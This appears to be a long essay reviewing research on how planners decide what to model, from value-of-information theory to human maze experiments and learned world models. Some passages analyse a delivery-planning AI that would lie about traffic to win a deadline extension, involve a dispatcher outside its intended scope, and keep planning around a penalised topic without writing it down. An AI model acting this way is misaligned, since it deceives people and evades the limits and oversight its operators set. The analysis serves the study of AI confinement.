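The value of checking the bridge peaks at just over 13 minutes when the probability is two thirds, because both routes then take an hour on average. A fact that can't change the choice is worth nothing, even if it makes a large difference to the outcome. If Route A took 110 minutes, the planner would take Route B whether the bridge was open or closed, so it would have no reason to check, although a closed bridge would still delay the van by an hour.

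### Putting a price on thinking

Howard's theory concerns information that a planner gets from outside, such as by calling the bridge operator. But if the bridge closes to let ships through at high tide, and the planner already has a tide table, it only has to work out whether the bridge will be open. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends Howard's theory to information that results from thinking. Relevance judgments mostly concern this kind of information, because a planner with wide background knowledge has to decide which parts of it to use.

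The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for choosing well after allowing for the time and effort of deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, by contrast, describes a perfectly rational agent as one that knows all its options, foresees their consequences and can solve any optimisation problem needed to choose among them. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, point out that finding the best action can be a serious computational problem even for an agent with a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every outcome.

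In the early 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for choosing what to think about. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the cost of the computation. In the notation of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b' \mid c}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b'] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\big] - \text{cost}(c)$$

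Here $b$ is what the planner believes now, $c$ is the computation, and $b'$ is what the planner might believe afterwards. The planner should perform the computation with the highest value and start acting when no computation has a positive value. If consulting the tide table is equivalent to a 1-minute delay, doing so is worth $4 - 1 = 3$ minutes when the bridge is open with probability 0.9. When the probability is 0.99, the value is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ minutes, so the planner should ignore the tides.

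The rule therefore brings more factors into the task model when thinking takes less time. If consulting the table took only 0.1 minutes, it would be worthwhile in both cases. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. It makes the decision better in expectation if it has any chance of changing the choice. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. If thinking were free, the rule would bring in every factor that had any chance of improving the plan.

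The same thing happens when a planner chooses between whole models. *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* (2013) considers a system with several models of one domain that take different amounts of time to solve. With more time, the system can use more of the models, so the best one available never gets worse. The system then subtracts the loss from delay to decide how long to spend. A faster computer would have a similar effect. A more detailed model doesn't always cover more of the domain, since it might only contain a better road map.

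### Hazards and levers

The planner can't open the bridge, so the bridge can enter only its task model. The dispatcher could also enter its effect model. Suppose the planner could ask the dispatcher to extend a delivery deadline. An extension would be worth as much as saving 10 minutes, and the dispatcher would grant it with probability 0.5. Modelling the dispatcher well enough to make the request costs the equivalent of 2 minutes. The expected net gain is

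$$0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 3 \text{ minutes.}$$

Strictly speaking, this is the value of having another action available, not of knowing a fact. Russell and Wefald's formula covers both, because the planner can discover by thinking that an action it had no reason to choose is the best one. The rule that justifies modeling the bridge therefore also justifies modeling the dispatcher.

Checking the bridge becomes less valuable as the planner becomes more certain that it is open, but modelling the dispatcher becomes more valuable as agreement becomes more likely. When the probability of agreement is 0.9, the net gain from modelling the dispatcher is 7 minutes. A planner that knows its surroundings well may therefore have few hazards left to check and still have many levers worth using.

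The rule includes the probability of success, the benefit and the time spent thinking, but not scope (whether the firm intended the planner to involve the dispatcher) or honesty. If a false report of heavy traffic would win the extension with probability 0.8, the net gain would be 6 minutes, and the planner would prefer the false report to the honest request unless its objective penalized lying.

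### Penalties and hard constraints

The firm could try to limit the planner's scope by adding a penalty of 4 minutes to any plan that involves the dispatcher. On a normal day, this is enough to keep the dispatcher out:

$$0.5 \times 10 - 2 - 4 = -1$$

On a day when the stakes are three times as high, the extension is worth 30 minutes and the dispatcher comes back in:

$$0.5 \times 30 - 2 - 4 = 9$$

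With these numbers, the penalty fails whenever the extension is worth more than 12 minutes. It can also fail on a normal day if the planner learns to word its request more persuasively. If the dispatcher agreed eight times in ten, the planner would gain $0.8 \times 10 - 2 - 4 = 2$ minutes after the penalty.

Raising the penalty in line with the stakes would not solve the firm's problem. If the penalty also tripled, the net gain would still be $15 - 2 - 12 = 1$ minute, because the cost of modelling the dispatcher would stay the same. To keep the dispatcher out of the model whatever the stakes, the penalty has to be at least as large as the expected benefit. The firm would therefore need to know in advance how useful the dispatcher could be, including to a more capable planner.

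A hard constraint removes the forbidden plans from the comparison instead of lowering their scores, so the planner can't choose a plan that includes the extension, however much it is worth. The firm loses the most from this when the stakes are highest. On the busy day, it gives up an expected gain of 13 minutes, which is the 15-minute benefit minus the 2 minutes spent on modelling.

Like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules, a hard constraint protects only what somebody has described. If the firm's constraint covers the dispatcher but not the depot manager, who can also grant extensions, the planner will apply the ordinary value-of-information rule to the manager.

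### Deciding what to think about

To apply the rule, a planner has to estimate how much a fact would improve its plan, which also takes thought. It could first consider whether to make the estimate, but that would take still more thought. This is the regress of metareasoning (reasoning about which further reasoning is worth doing).

Icard's *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014) traces the worry to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to choose would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1967 he gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. The digit follows from basic facts about π, so the person would have to compute it, even if that cost more than they could win.

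Icard replies that nobody can consult the theory before every choice, because consulting it is a kind of deliberation and sometimes it is best not to deliberate. But a designer can use the theory beforehand to choose a quick rule, which the agent then follows without deliberating about whether to.

Icard tested this in a simulation with randomly generated decisions, in which outcomes were worth up to 100 points. Before choosing, an agent could draw random samples from its model of the world, but it lost points for each one. Among agents that always drew the same number of samples, those that drew two or three did best, averaging 67.4 points after deductions. An agent that drew nine averaged only 61.1. Another agent used a crude rule based only on the deduction per sample, drawing one sample when the deduction was large and 15 when it was very small. It averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted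 the equivalent of an extra sample for applying the rule.

More elaborate metareasoning can take more computation than it saves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* explains that a good reasoner that metareasons perfectly will often reach the same decision as one that doesn't metareason at all, but will use more computation to do so. A moderate amount of metareasoning can be better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

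The full value of a computation is also hard to calculate because it depends on what the planner would think about next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition in full, which assumes that the planner chooses its later computations optimally. According to *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), earlier research avoided the general problem by simplifying it in various ways. The usual simplification is the myopic approximation, which *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) defines as the improvement the agent would get if it stopped immediately after the computation. The formula above is myopic if the planner applies it to one computation at a time.

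Myopia leads a planner to overlook facts that are useful only in combination, as the roadworks and the van's height were. Suppose Route A still takes 60 minutes, and the only alternative takes 30 minutes if both a tunnel and a ferry are running, but 120 minutes otherwise. Each is running with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If the planner learns only that the tunnel is running, the alternative still takes 75 minutes on average, so the planner chooses Route A anyway. By the myopic calculation, checking the tunnel is worthless, and so is checking the ferry. Yet knowing about both reduces the average trip to

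$$0.25 \times 30 + 0.75 \times 60 = 52.5 \text{ minutes,}$$

a saving of 7.5 minutes. If each check costs 2 minutes and the planner skips the ferry when the tunnel is closed, it spends 3 minutes on average and comes out 4.5 minutes ahead.

A myopic planner therefore tends to have a smaller task model than it should. This is weak protection against widening the model, because it comes from an error in the planner's estimates that looking two steps ahead avoids. It also doesn't exclude the dispatcher, since modelling the dispatcher is useful even without any other fact.

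### Language models that learn when to plan

Training can replace much of this calculation. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, taught a language model with 8 billion parameters to decide when to plan in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. At each step, the model could write a new plan or continue with the old one. They define the benefit of planning as the expected future reward under the new plan minus the expected future reward under the old one. The cost is

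$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

where the terms stand for the text the model writes, the time it takes, and the harm from changing plans too often. The model never calculates the benefit. It first learned from examples in which a larger model planned at varying intervals. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress in the game, with the option of subtracting a charge for the length of its plans.

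The examples were essential. A model that skipped them and went straight to reinforcement learning did worse when it could plan than when it couldn't. Untrained models prompted to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or not at all. After both stages of training, the small model slightly outscored an untrained model with 70 billion parameters (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% less text.

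The experiments also showed that more planning can make an agent worse. The untrained larger model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In a test of finding a path through a network, the agent that planned before every move retraced its steps most often. This qualifies the claim that more factors become worth considering when thinking takes less computation, because unnecessary replanning would do harm even if writing the plans took no computation. However, Paglieri and colleagues propose a formula in which this harm shrinks as the plans get better. They did not measure the harm directly, but if the formula is roughly right, more capable planners will have less reason to limit their planning.

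A higher penalty for long plans made the agent plan less often and more briefly, without greatly reducing its performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that well-trained agents start to do some of their planning without writing it down. That would be a problem for a firm that penalised its planner for writing about the dispatcher, because the planner might mention the dispatcher less but still take them into account.

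### Factors without a variable

A planner can't estimate the value of a factor for which it has no variable. Without a variable for the dispatcher, it has no probability of an extension and no benefit to multiply by that probability. This is the main limit of the value of information as a rule for what to model, and decision theorists study it as unawareness.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to destroy an invasive cactus. She asks how likely the moth is to eat the cactus but doesn't consider that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Her probabilities can still be consistent, because standard decision theory takes the list of possibilities as given.

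They define an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes lacking a concept as well as having it but not thinking of it. Early industrialists, for example, had no concept of a global greenhouse effect. A delivery planner built on a language model has the concept of a dispatcher but may not consider involving one.

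*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as a result of limited computation, so only ordinary uncertainty remains once we account for that constraint. If that is right, more computing power would gradually remove unawareness. This is plausible for the dispatcher, but less so for facts that nobody has discovered, since finding them usually takes new evidence as well as more thought.

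In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø model how an agent's beliefs should change when it discovers a new possibility. In their model, the relative odds of the old possibilities stay the same. Suppose the delivery planner gives the bridge a probability of 0.9 of being open and 0.1 of being closed, then discovers that it is sometimes open only to cars. If it gives this new possibility a probability of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.08, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. Steele and Stefánsson argue that discoveries can disrupt beliefs much more than this. For instance, a ban on vans might suggest that the bridge is damaged, which would make a full closure more likely than before.

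The agent in that model never expects to discover anything. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome that means "none of the above". In the paper's example, a patient can take either of two medicines, and each may succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. Allowing each medicine to have some unknown effect raises the number to nine. The unknown outcome has its own utility, which is low for someone who fears surprises and high for someone who finds them exciting.

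Steele and Stefánsson also accept a catch-all possibility, but only for agents who suspect they are missing something. They apply it to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour the proposal in every case she can describe and still reject it because of what she can't foresee.

A catch-all lets a planner be cautious about unknown hazards without knowing what they are. It is less clear how a planner should treat unknown levers, and Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work. But a planner could still put a value on looking for them. Suppose its records show that on one difficult day in five, a search for options it hadn't considered saved 15 minutes, and that each search costs the equivalent of 1 minute. The expected net gain from searching is

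$$0.2 \times 15 - 1 = 2 \text{ minutes.}$$

The planner would then have a reason to search on difficult days even if its model had no variable for the dispatcher, and the search might reveal the dispatcher.

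## How human planners leave things out

Psychologists can test whether people choose what to model roughly as decision theory recommends by asking people who have just solved a problem which parts of it they noticed. In the most developed theory, value-guided construal, people choose their task models by Ho and colleagues' formula, usefulness minus mental effort. The theory specifies what an ideal planner with limited capacity would leave out, and the experiments check whether people leave out the same things.

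### Obstacles in a maze

Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot through a maze on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and several blue obstacles. The cross was always there but the obstacles changed, so every maze required a new plan. In the first experiment, people could see all seven obstacles and only had to decide which ones to take into account.

To predict which obstacles people would represent, Ho and colleagues had a computer try all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles. For each subset, it found the best route as though the other obstacles didn't exist, then scored that route in the full maze, subtracting one point for each step and one for each represented obstacle. An obstacle therefore belongs in the task model if including it saves more than one step on average.

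In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings were about 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the importance the theory predicted for an obstacle. The predictions also held when the obstacles disappeared at the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route beforehand.

Four further mazes included obstacles that were important but far from the best route, to test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path. For example, a wall might block every path on the left side of a maze. People who go right never pass the wall, but they need to consider it when choosing a direction. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted how often they were correct and how confident they were.

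Control groups saw the same mazes without planning a route. Some people looked at the pattern while waiting for a red dot to appear, and others followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. These groups' memories of the mazes explained some of the planners' answers, but the theory explained more. In two other experiments, with 167 and 179 people, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant pointed the mouse at it. People tended to uncover the obstacles that they should represent according to the theory.

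Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten other explanations, such as distance from the goal. Their theory was either the most or the second most important predictor on every measure. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path people took was more important. People's task models therefore seem to depend on other factors as well as usefulness.

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, examined one of these other influences using two existing sets of maze data and a new experiment. They found that attention spills over from relevant obstacles to their neighbours. People came closer to the theory's ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. A version of the theory with a "spotlight" of attention predicted their reports better than the original.

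Past experience may also affect what people leave out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* suggests that someone who mostly drives in southern California might learn to ignore ice, while a driver in North Dakota would learn to watch for it. The paper adds such habits to the theory as a bonus or penalty for each task model. In a simulation with two patches of ice, a driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drove over one patch but avoided the other. A driver with a strong habit drove over both and risked hitting parked cars. In the simulation, then, a large enough expected loss can override a moderate habit. But the simulation calculates that loss for the driver, and a real driver who isn't thinking about ice has no obvious way to calculate it.

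### Adding objects as the plan runs into them

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, see a paradox in any theory in which people choose the best task model before planning. To find out exactly how useful a task model is, a planner has to test it against the full environment, which takes more work than including everything from the start. Dennett's third robot had much the same trouble. Ho and colleagues had left open how people find good task models and did not claim that anyone tries all 128 subsets.

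In the "Just in Time" model, people add objects to their task model as they plan, so they don't have to judge in advance which obstacles will matter. They start with only the goal and the central cross, choose a route, and imagine following it while checking the next square. If an obstacle is in the way, they add it to the task model and plan again from there. An object they haven't needed for a while may fade from memory.

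Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and ran new experiments in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through obstacles, then answered questions about where the obstacles had been. The table shows how closely each theory's predictions correlated with what people did. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative value means people tended to do the opposite of what the theory predicted.

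| What people did | Participants | Just in Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered obstacles after planning a route | 78 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles, first set of mazes | 167 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles, second set of mazes | 179 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Remembered obstacles after predicting a ball's fall | 220 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same, with scenes designed to separate the theories | 50 | 0.84 | −0.65 |

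Because the two theories make almost the same predictions about memory in the mazes and the ordinary ball scenes, Chen and colleagues built scenes for the last experiment in which the theories disagree. In some, the ball was certain to hit an obstacle but would have landed in the same bucket without it. Value-guided construal predicts that people will leave this obstacle out because it makes no difference to the answer. In other scenes, the ball had about an even chance of hitting an obstacle that would send it to a different bucket. People had better memory for the obstacles that the ball was certain to hit, as the Just in Time model predicts.

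This is strong evidence about how people predict falling objects, especially since Chen and colleagues kept the settings from the previous experiment instead of adjusting them to fit the new results. The result doesn't seem to come only from where people looked. In a separate test, 100 people remembered solid obstacles better than identical shapes that the ball passed through. The ball experiments are less direct evidence about planning because nobody had to choose an action. The best evidence about planning is which hidden obstacles people uncovered in the mazes.

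In 40 randomly generated mazes, the Just in Time model also represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal, because it ignores obstacles on routes it never tries.

If people do plan this way, they should be better at finding hazards than things that could help them. A driver who imagines a delivery route may find roadworks on it and add them to the task model. But imagining the route won't reveal that a dispatcher would have sent a second van if asked. Chen and colleagues tested only scenes in which everything relevant was visible and affected only what was near it. They suggest that in familiar places people also use past experience to choose what to represent, and a driver would probably need such experience to think of the dispatcher.

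### Small models built for one question

Most everyday problems don't come with every relevant object on a screen. Someone predicting the winner of a boat race might have to consider an injury, the weather or an old pair of oars. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people retrieve a small part of what they know, build a temporary model from it and reason within that model. They write this as

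$$P(A \mid \tau, K') \approx P(A \mid \tau, K)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $\tau$ is the problem, $K$ is everything the person knows and $K'$ is the part they retrieve. The proposal allows for Fodor's isotropy because anything in $K$ could end up in $K'$. But the person only has to weigh the few facts that do.

Wong and colleagues built a system that works this way. A language model, Llama 3.1, read a story about a sports tournament, listed the factors that mattered and how they affected one another, and wrote a short program representing them. A standard algorithm then calculated the probabilities. In one story, an athlete had taken an energy drink, and the program multiplied that athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

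People read the same stories and judged the athletes' strength and effort and who would win the next match. One group of 78 received detailed explanations of how each sport worked, and another of 80 received brief ones. A third group of 20 read stories containing unexpected details invented by 20 other people, such as the energy drink. The program's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of a group matched the other half. The language model on its own matched people less well, particularly when the stories included invented details. Its answer about who was faster sometimes changed after a single surprising result.

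These results support the idea that people reason consistently within a small model, but they provide less evidence about how people decide what goes into it. The stories mentioned the energy drink, so the people judging them didn't have to think of it. In the program, the language model chose the relevant factors, and Wong and colleagues don't explain how. It also made mistakes. For instance, it often failed to represent that an injury in one match would affect later ones until the researchers supplied a suitable example.

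### What chess masters see

Expert knowledge changes what a person notices and how much effort they need to represent it. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. In positions from real games with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, compared with about four for the beginner. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Later research with more players found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random boards, much smaller than on real ones.

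Chase and Simon explained this by chunking, which means storing several things in memory as one familiar unit. Players tended to put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses. Pieces within a burst were often close together, the same colour or defending one another. A master can remember a castled king, a rook and three pawns as a single pattern, while a beginner might remember them as five separate pieces.

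Chunking reduces the effort of representing a position. If the effort a task model takes depends on how many units it contains, a master can represent more of the board with the same effort. Familiar patterns also suggest moves, so the master doesn't have to consider most of the legal ones. In slides for the Deep RL Course, Ho cites Tichomirov and Poznyanskaya's 1966 study of expert eye movements to illustrate how an expert can focus on interactions among a few pieces.

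Chess experts recognise larger patterns on the board than beginners do, but they consider a narrower range of moves, spending little time on any that the patterns don't suggest. This works well as long as experience has taught them to consider the best move.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 how quickly a useful habit can stop people from seeing an easier method. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice:

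$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

After solving several problems by the same long method, people received one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The long method still works, since $49 - 23 - 3 - 3 = 20$, but so does $23 - 3 = 20$. Most people who had practised the long method continued to use it, while people without the practice nearly always found the short one. Many of those who had practised also struggled with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, where the long method gives 42 and the only simple solution is $28 - 3$.

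This is the Einstellung effect, the failure to see a better solution because attention is on a familiar one. It also affects experts in their own field. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a well-known pattern that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took only three. The players found the familiar solution and said they were looking for a better one, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at squares important to the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, strong players could find the shorter solution.

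The players had the knowledge and skill they needed and were trying to find an alternative, but their first idea kept directing their attention without their realising it. A person's claim to have searched for other options is therefore poor evidence that they did.

In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić and his co-authors found that a familiar solution reduced chess experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, but the effect shrank as skill increased. This suggests that rigidity may be partly a stage on the way to greater expertise, at least in a game where players regularly lose to opponents who saw something they missed.

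People can also overlook something they are looking at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had added a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Failing to notice something visible while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness. All 25 people without medical training also missed the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better, though the groups were small.

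The gorilla study is less informative about planning than the chess problem. Noticing the gorilla would not have helped the radiologists with their assigned task of finding nodules, whereas the chess players wanted a shorter checkmate and would have benefited from a wider model of their task.

### Why it can be rational to stay rigid

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, argue that rigidity can result from avoiding two kinds of mental effort. The first is the effort of representing details, which value-guided construal already accounts for, and the second is the effort of switching from one way of representing a problem to another.

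They tested this in two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho describes mazes made of blocks with notches in them. At first the notches were useless, so people could treat each block as a solid obstacle. In later mazes the notches provided shortcuts, but many people still went around the blocks. A computer model that avoided both complexity and switching explained people's good and bad choices and how long they took to make them.

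Suppose using the notches saves 3 steps per maze, and representing them takes effort worth 1 step. Switching to the more detailed task model costs the equivalent of 10 steps, but a person only has to do it once. Over $n$ mazes, the net gain is

$$n(3 - 1) - 10$$

Switching is worthwhile only if more than five mazes are left. Someone with three left would lose 4 steps' worth of effort by switching, even though every maze has a better route. So not switching can look like a mistake in each maze but be sensible overall.

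This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe the effort of switching directly, and almost any rigid behaviour would look rational if switching took enough effort. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths reduced this problem by specifying their predictions in advance and requiring the same model to explain reaction times as well as routes. But even a good fit doesn't show that people weigh the effort of switching against the benefits. Someone who sees only solid blocks doesn't know that a notch would save 3 steps, so they may be continuing a habit that usually works.

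The notches also differ from the obstacles in the earlier maze experiments. People who leave an obstacle out of their plan bump into it and learn that something was missing, but people who overlook a shortcut such as a notch still reach the goal and don't find out. The water-jar and chess problems are similar because the familiar method gives a correct answer. People who have learned to treat only a few things as relevant can therefore keep doing so even when considering more would help, because nothing shows them what they missed.

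These experiments give some support to the expectation that planners stay within a limited scope, but they aren't evidence of confinement. The shorter checkmate and the notches were within the assigned task, so the experiments don't show how people treat useful things outside it. The narrowness is also easy to overcome. In Karl Duncker's candle problem from the 1940s, people have to attach a lit candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Many don't think of emptying the box and tacking it to the wall as a shelf. According to SPSP, everyone accepts this solution when they see it, so the missing idea was already part of their background knowledge, and a hint was enough to bring it into their task model.

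### Planners with different costs

People keep their task models narrow partly because their working memory is small and changing how they think about a problem takes effort. An AI planner may have room for a much more detailed model. Chen and colleagues compared planning methods in randomly generated mazes, using different penalties for computation and for representing objects. The Just in Time model did best in most cases. But when computation was penalized heavily and representing objects lightly, the best method was to include every object from the start, which avoids repeated replanning. The mazes were small, and a city contains far too many objects to include them all, but the result shows that a good way for people to plan may be a poor one for a system with more memory.

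Switching to another approach may also be easier for a machine. After finding the five-move checkmate, a chess player can't forget it and search the board again without its influence. A program can start again without any record of its first solution, or run many copies that begin with different task models. These methods help only if some attempts include something new. Language models can make Einstellung-like errors too, so more memory and more attempts don't guarantee flexibility.

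The most important difference may be how the planner learns. A person who walks around a block never finds out how much time the notch would have saved. But if a developer trains an AI on thousands of attempts at the same maze and rewards shorter routes, an attempt that happens to use the notch will score higher. Training can then make the AI more likely to take the shortcut, even if no single attempt showed that anything was missing.

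## What learned world models keep

A learned world model develops its way of representing the world during training, rather than using terms chosen by a programmer. The information it keeps depends on which errors the training corrects. A developer can train a model to predict everything it observes or only what a planner needs to choose well, and the two models may keep very different information.

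The usual way to train a model to predict everything is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to give the recorded observations as high a probability as possible. If the delivery firm's records come from a camera at the depot, the model has to predict the pigeons on the roof as well as the vans. Errors in predicting the pigeons lower that probability even though no route depends on them, and a small model that uses capacity to predict pigeons has less left for vans.

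Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a model with limited capacity should be accurate only where accuracy helps planning. They prove that maximum likelihood can choose a model that supports the planner's decisions only approximately, even when one that supports them perfectly is available. In their experiments on small tasks, such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, models trained to support decisions generally led to better performance than models trained by maximum likelihood, especially when the models had to be very simple.

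### A light that doesn't matter

Grimm and colleagues use the Bellman update, a standard step in planning, to define what a model may get wrong. The planner starts with a rough guess of how good each state is. It then replaces each guess with the reward it expects now plus the guessed value of the state it expects to reach next, discounted because that state lies in the future:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

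Here $v$ is the guess, $\pi$ is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the planner is evaluating, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount. Repeating the update eventually gives the true long-run value of following the policy from each state.

Suppose a van is either empty or full. Loading an empty van succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns nothing, while delivering from a full van earns 10 and leaves it empty. A faulty light above the loading bay is on or off at random, with equal probability, so there are four combinations of van and light. The planner guesses that an empty van is worth 5 and a full one 10, and it uses a discount of 0.9. If the policy is to load whenever the van is empty, the update for an empty van is

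$$0 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5) = 8.1.$$

The light doesn't appear in the calculation. A model in which the light was always on would also give 8.1, and so would a model with only two states, empty and full. Merging states this way is a form of state abstraction. It does no harm here because the light affects neither the rewards nor the chance of loading the van.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same Bellman updates on all of them:

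$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The functions can be value estimates or any others that assign a number to each state. Value equivalence includes state abstraction, but it can also simplify a model whose states can't be neatly grouped.

### When only the true environment is left

If we add a function that assigns 1 to every state in which the light is on and 0 to the others, the model in which the light is always on no longer qualifies. For an empty van, that model gives 0.9, but the correct update is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

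Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions never makes a failed model pass, and it can make a model that had passed fail. Eventually only the true environment remains, provided that the policies together cover every action in every state and that any other function is a weighted sum of the ones used. The example has four states and two actions, so if the planner already knows the rewards, two policies (always load and always deliver) and four suitable functions are enough. If the system can't represent the true environment, no model passes every test and training can only approximate it.

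*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that a planner can consider many policies without having to model everything. It requires a model to give the right long-run value for each policy under one fixed reward, instead of the right update for arbitrary functions. The test then no longer includes the function that tracks the light, because the light earns the firm nothing. As long as the policies don't react to the light, a model can describe its behaviour in any way. Even when the model has to give the right value for every possible policy, several different models may qualify, and the best policy according to any of them is also the best in the real environment.

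The light would matter again if the planner had a second job, such as keeping the depot well lit. It would also matter if the set of policies included one that loads only when the light is on, because the number of deliveries would then depend on how often the light was on.

Unlike the light, the dispatcher affects the value of a route, because the dispatcher's second van changes how long the northern stops take on Fridays. A model that gives the right value for each route has to reflect the dispatcher's habits in some form, though that form may be hard to recognise. The model might contain only a quantity that rises on Friday afternoons and makes the northern stops quicker, much as a model of the electricity bill could contain a stand-in for the freezer. Training for decisions therefore removes things because they make no difference to the reward, not because they lie outside the assigned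 domain.

The firm could try to narrow the effect model by leaving the false traffic report out of the policies used in training. Training would then not test the model's predictions about the report. The model could overestimate or underestimate the report's effects, and a planner that later considered the report might expect far more from it than it would deliver. Grimm and colleagues also point out that if the one policy left out happens to be the best, a planner that relies on the model may choose a worse one. A firm that wants confinement intends this result, but a developer who trains for performance alone has a reason to put the missing policy back.

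### Superhuman play with a narrow model

MuZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a learned model built only for making decisions. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, although nobody had given its model the rules. The model had to predict rewards, promising moves and how well the game would turn out, but training did not require it to reproduce the board.

The two papers on value equivalence offer an explanation for this success. The first suggests that MuZero did better than similar programs because its training covered many policies and many functions. The second proves, under mild assumptions, that MuZero's training reduces an upper limit on the error in its long-run values. A change to MuZero based on this analysis slightly but significantly improved its scores on Atari games.

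MuZero is good evidence that a system can be highly skilled without a broad model. Like machine translation, it is weak evidence that a planner's model will stay confined to its task, because modeling anything outside the game could not have helped it play.

### What varied goals require

MuZero learned each game separately, whereas Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. They prove that the better the agent pursues those goals, the more accurate the model implied by its choices must be.

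They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a crash that destroys the van. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the depot, then load the van", or a choice between such sequences, and its depth, $n$, is the number of steps. A failure rate of $\delta$ means that on every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

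In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability that a van taking Elm Street arrives on time. The observer gives the agent the goal of sending the van down Elm Street 100 times and correctly betting, at the start, whether more than $r$ of the trips will arrive on time. The agent's first action shows which way it bet. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent will bet on more than 60 when $r$ is 60, and on at most 80 when $r$ is 80. Its bet switches when $r$ is about 70, so the observer can estimate the probability without looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers a model of the whole environment.

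An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the observer's estimate, then

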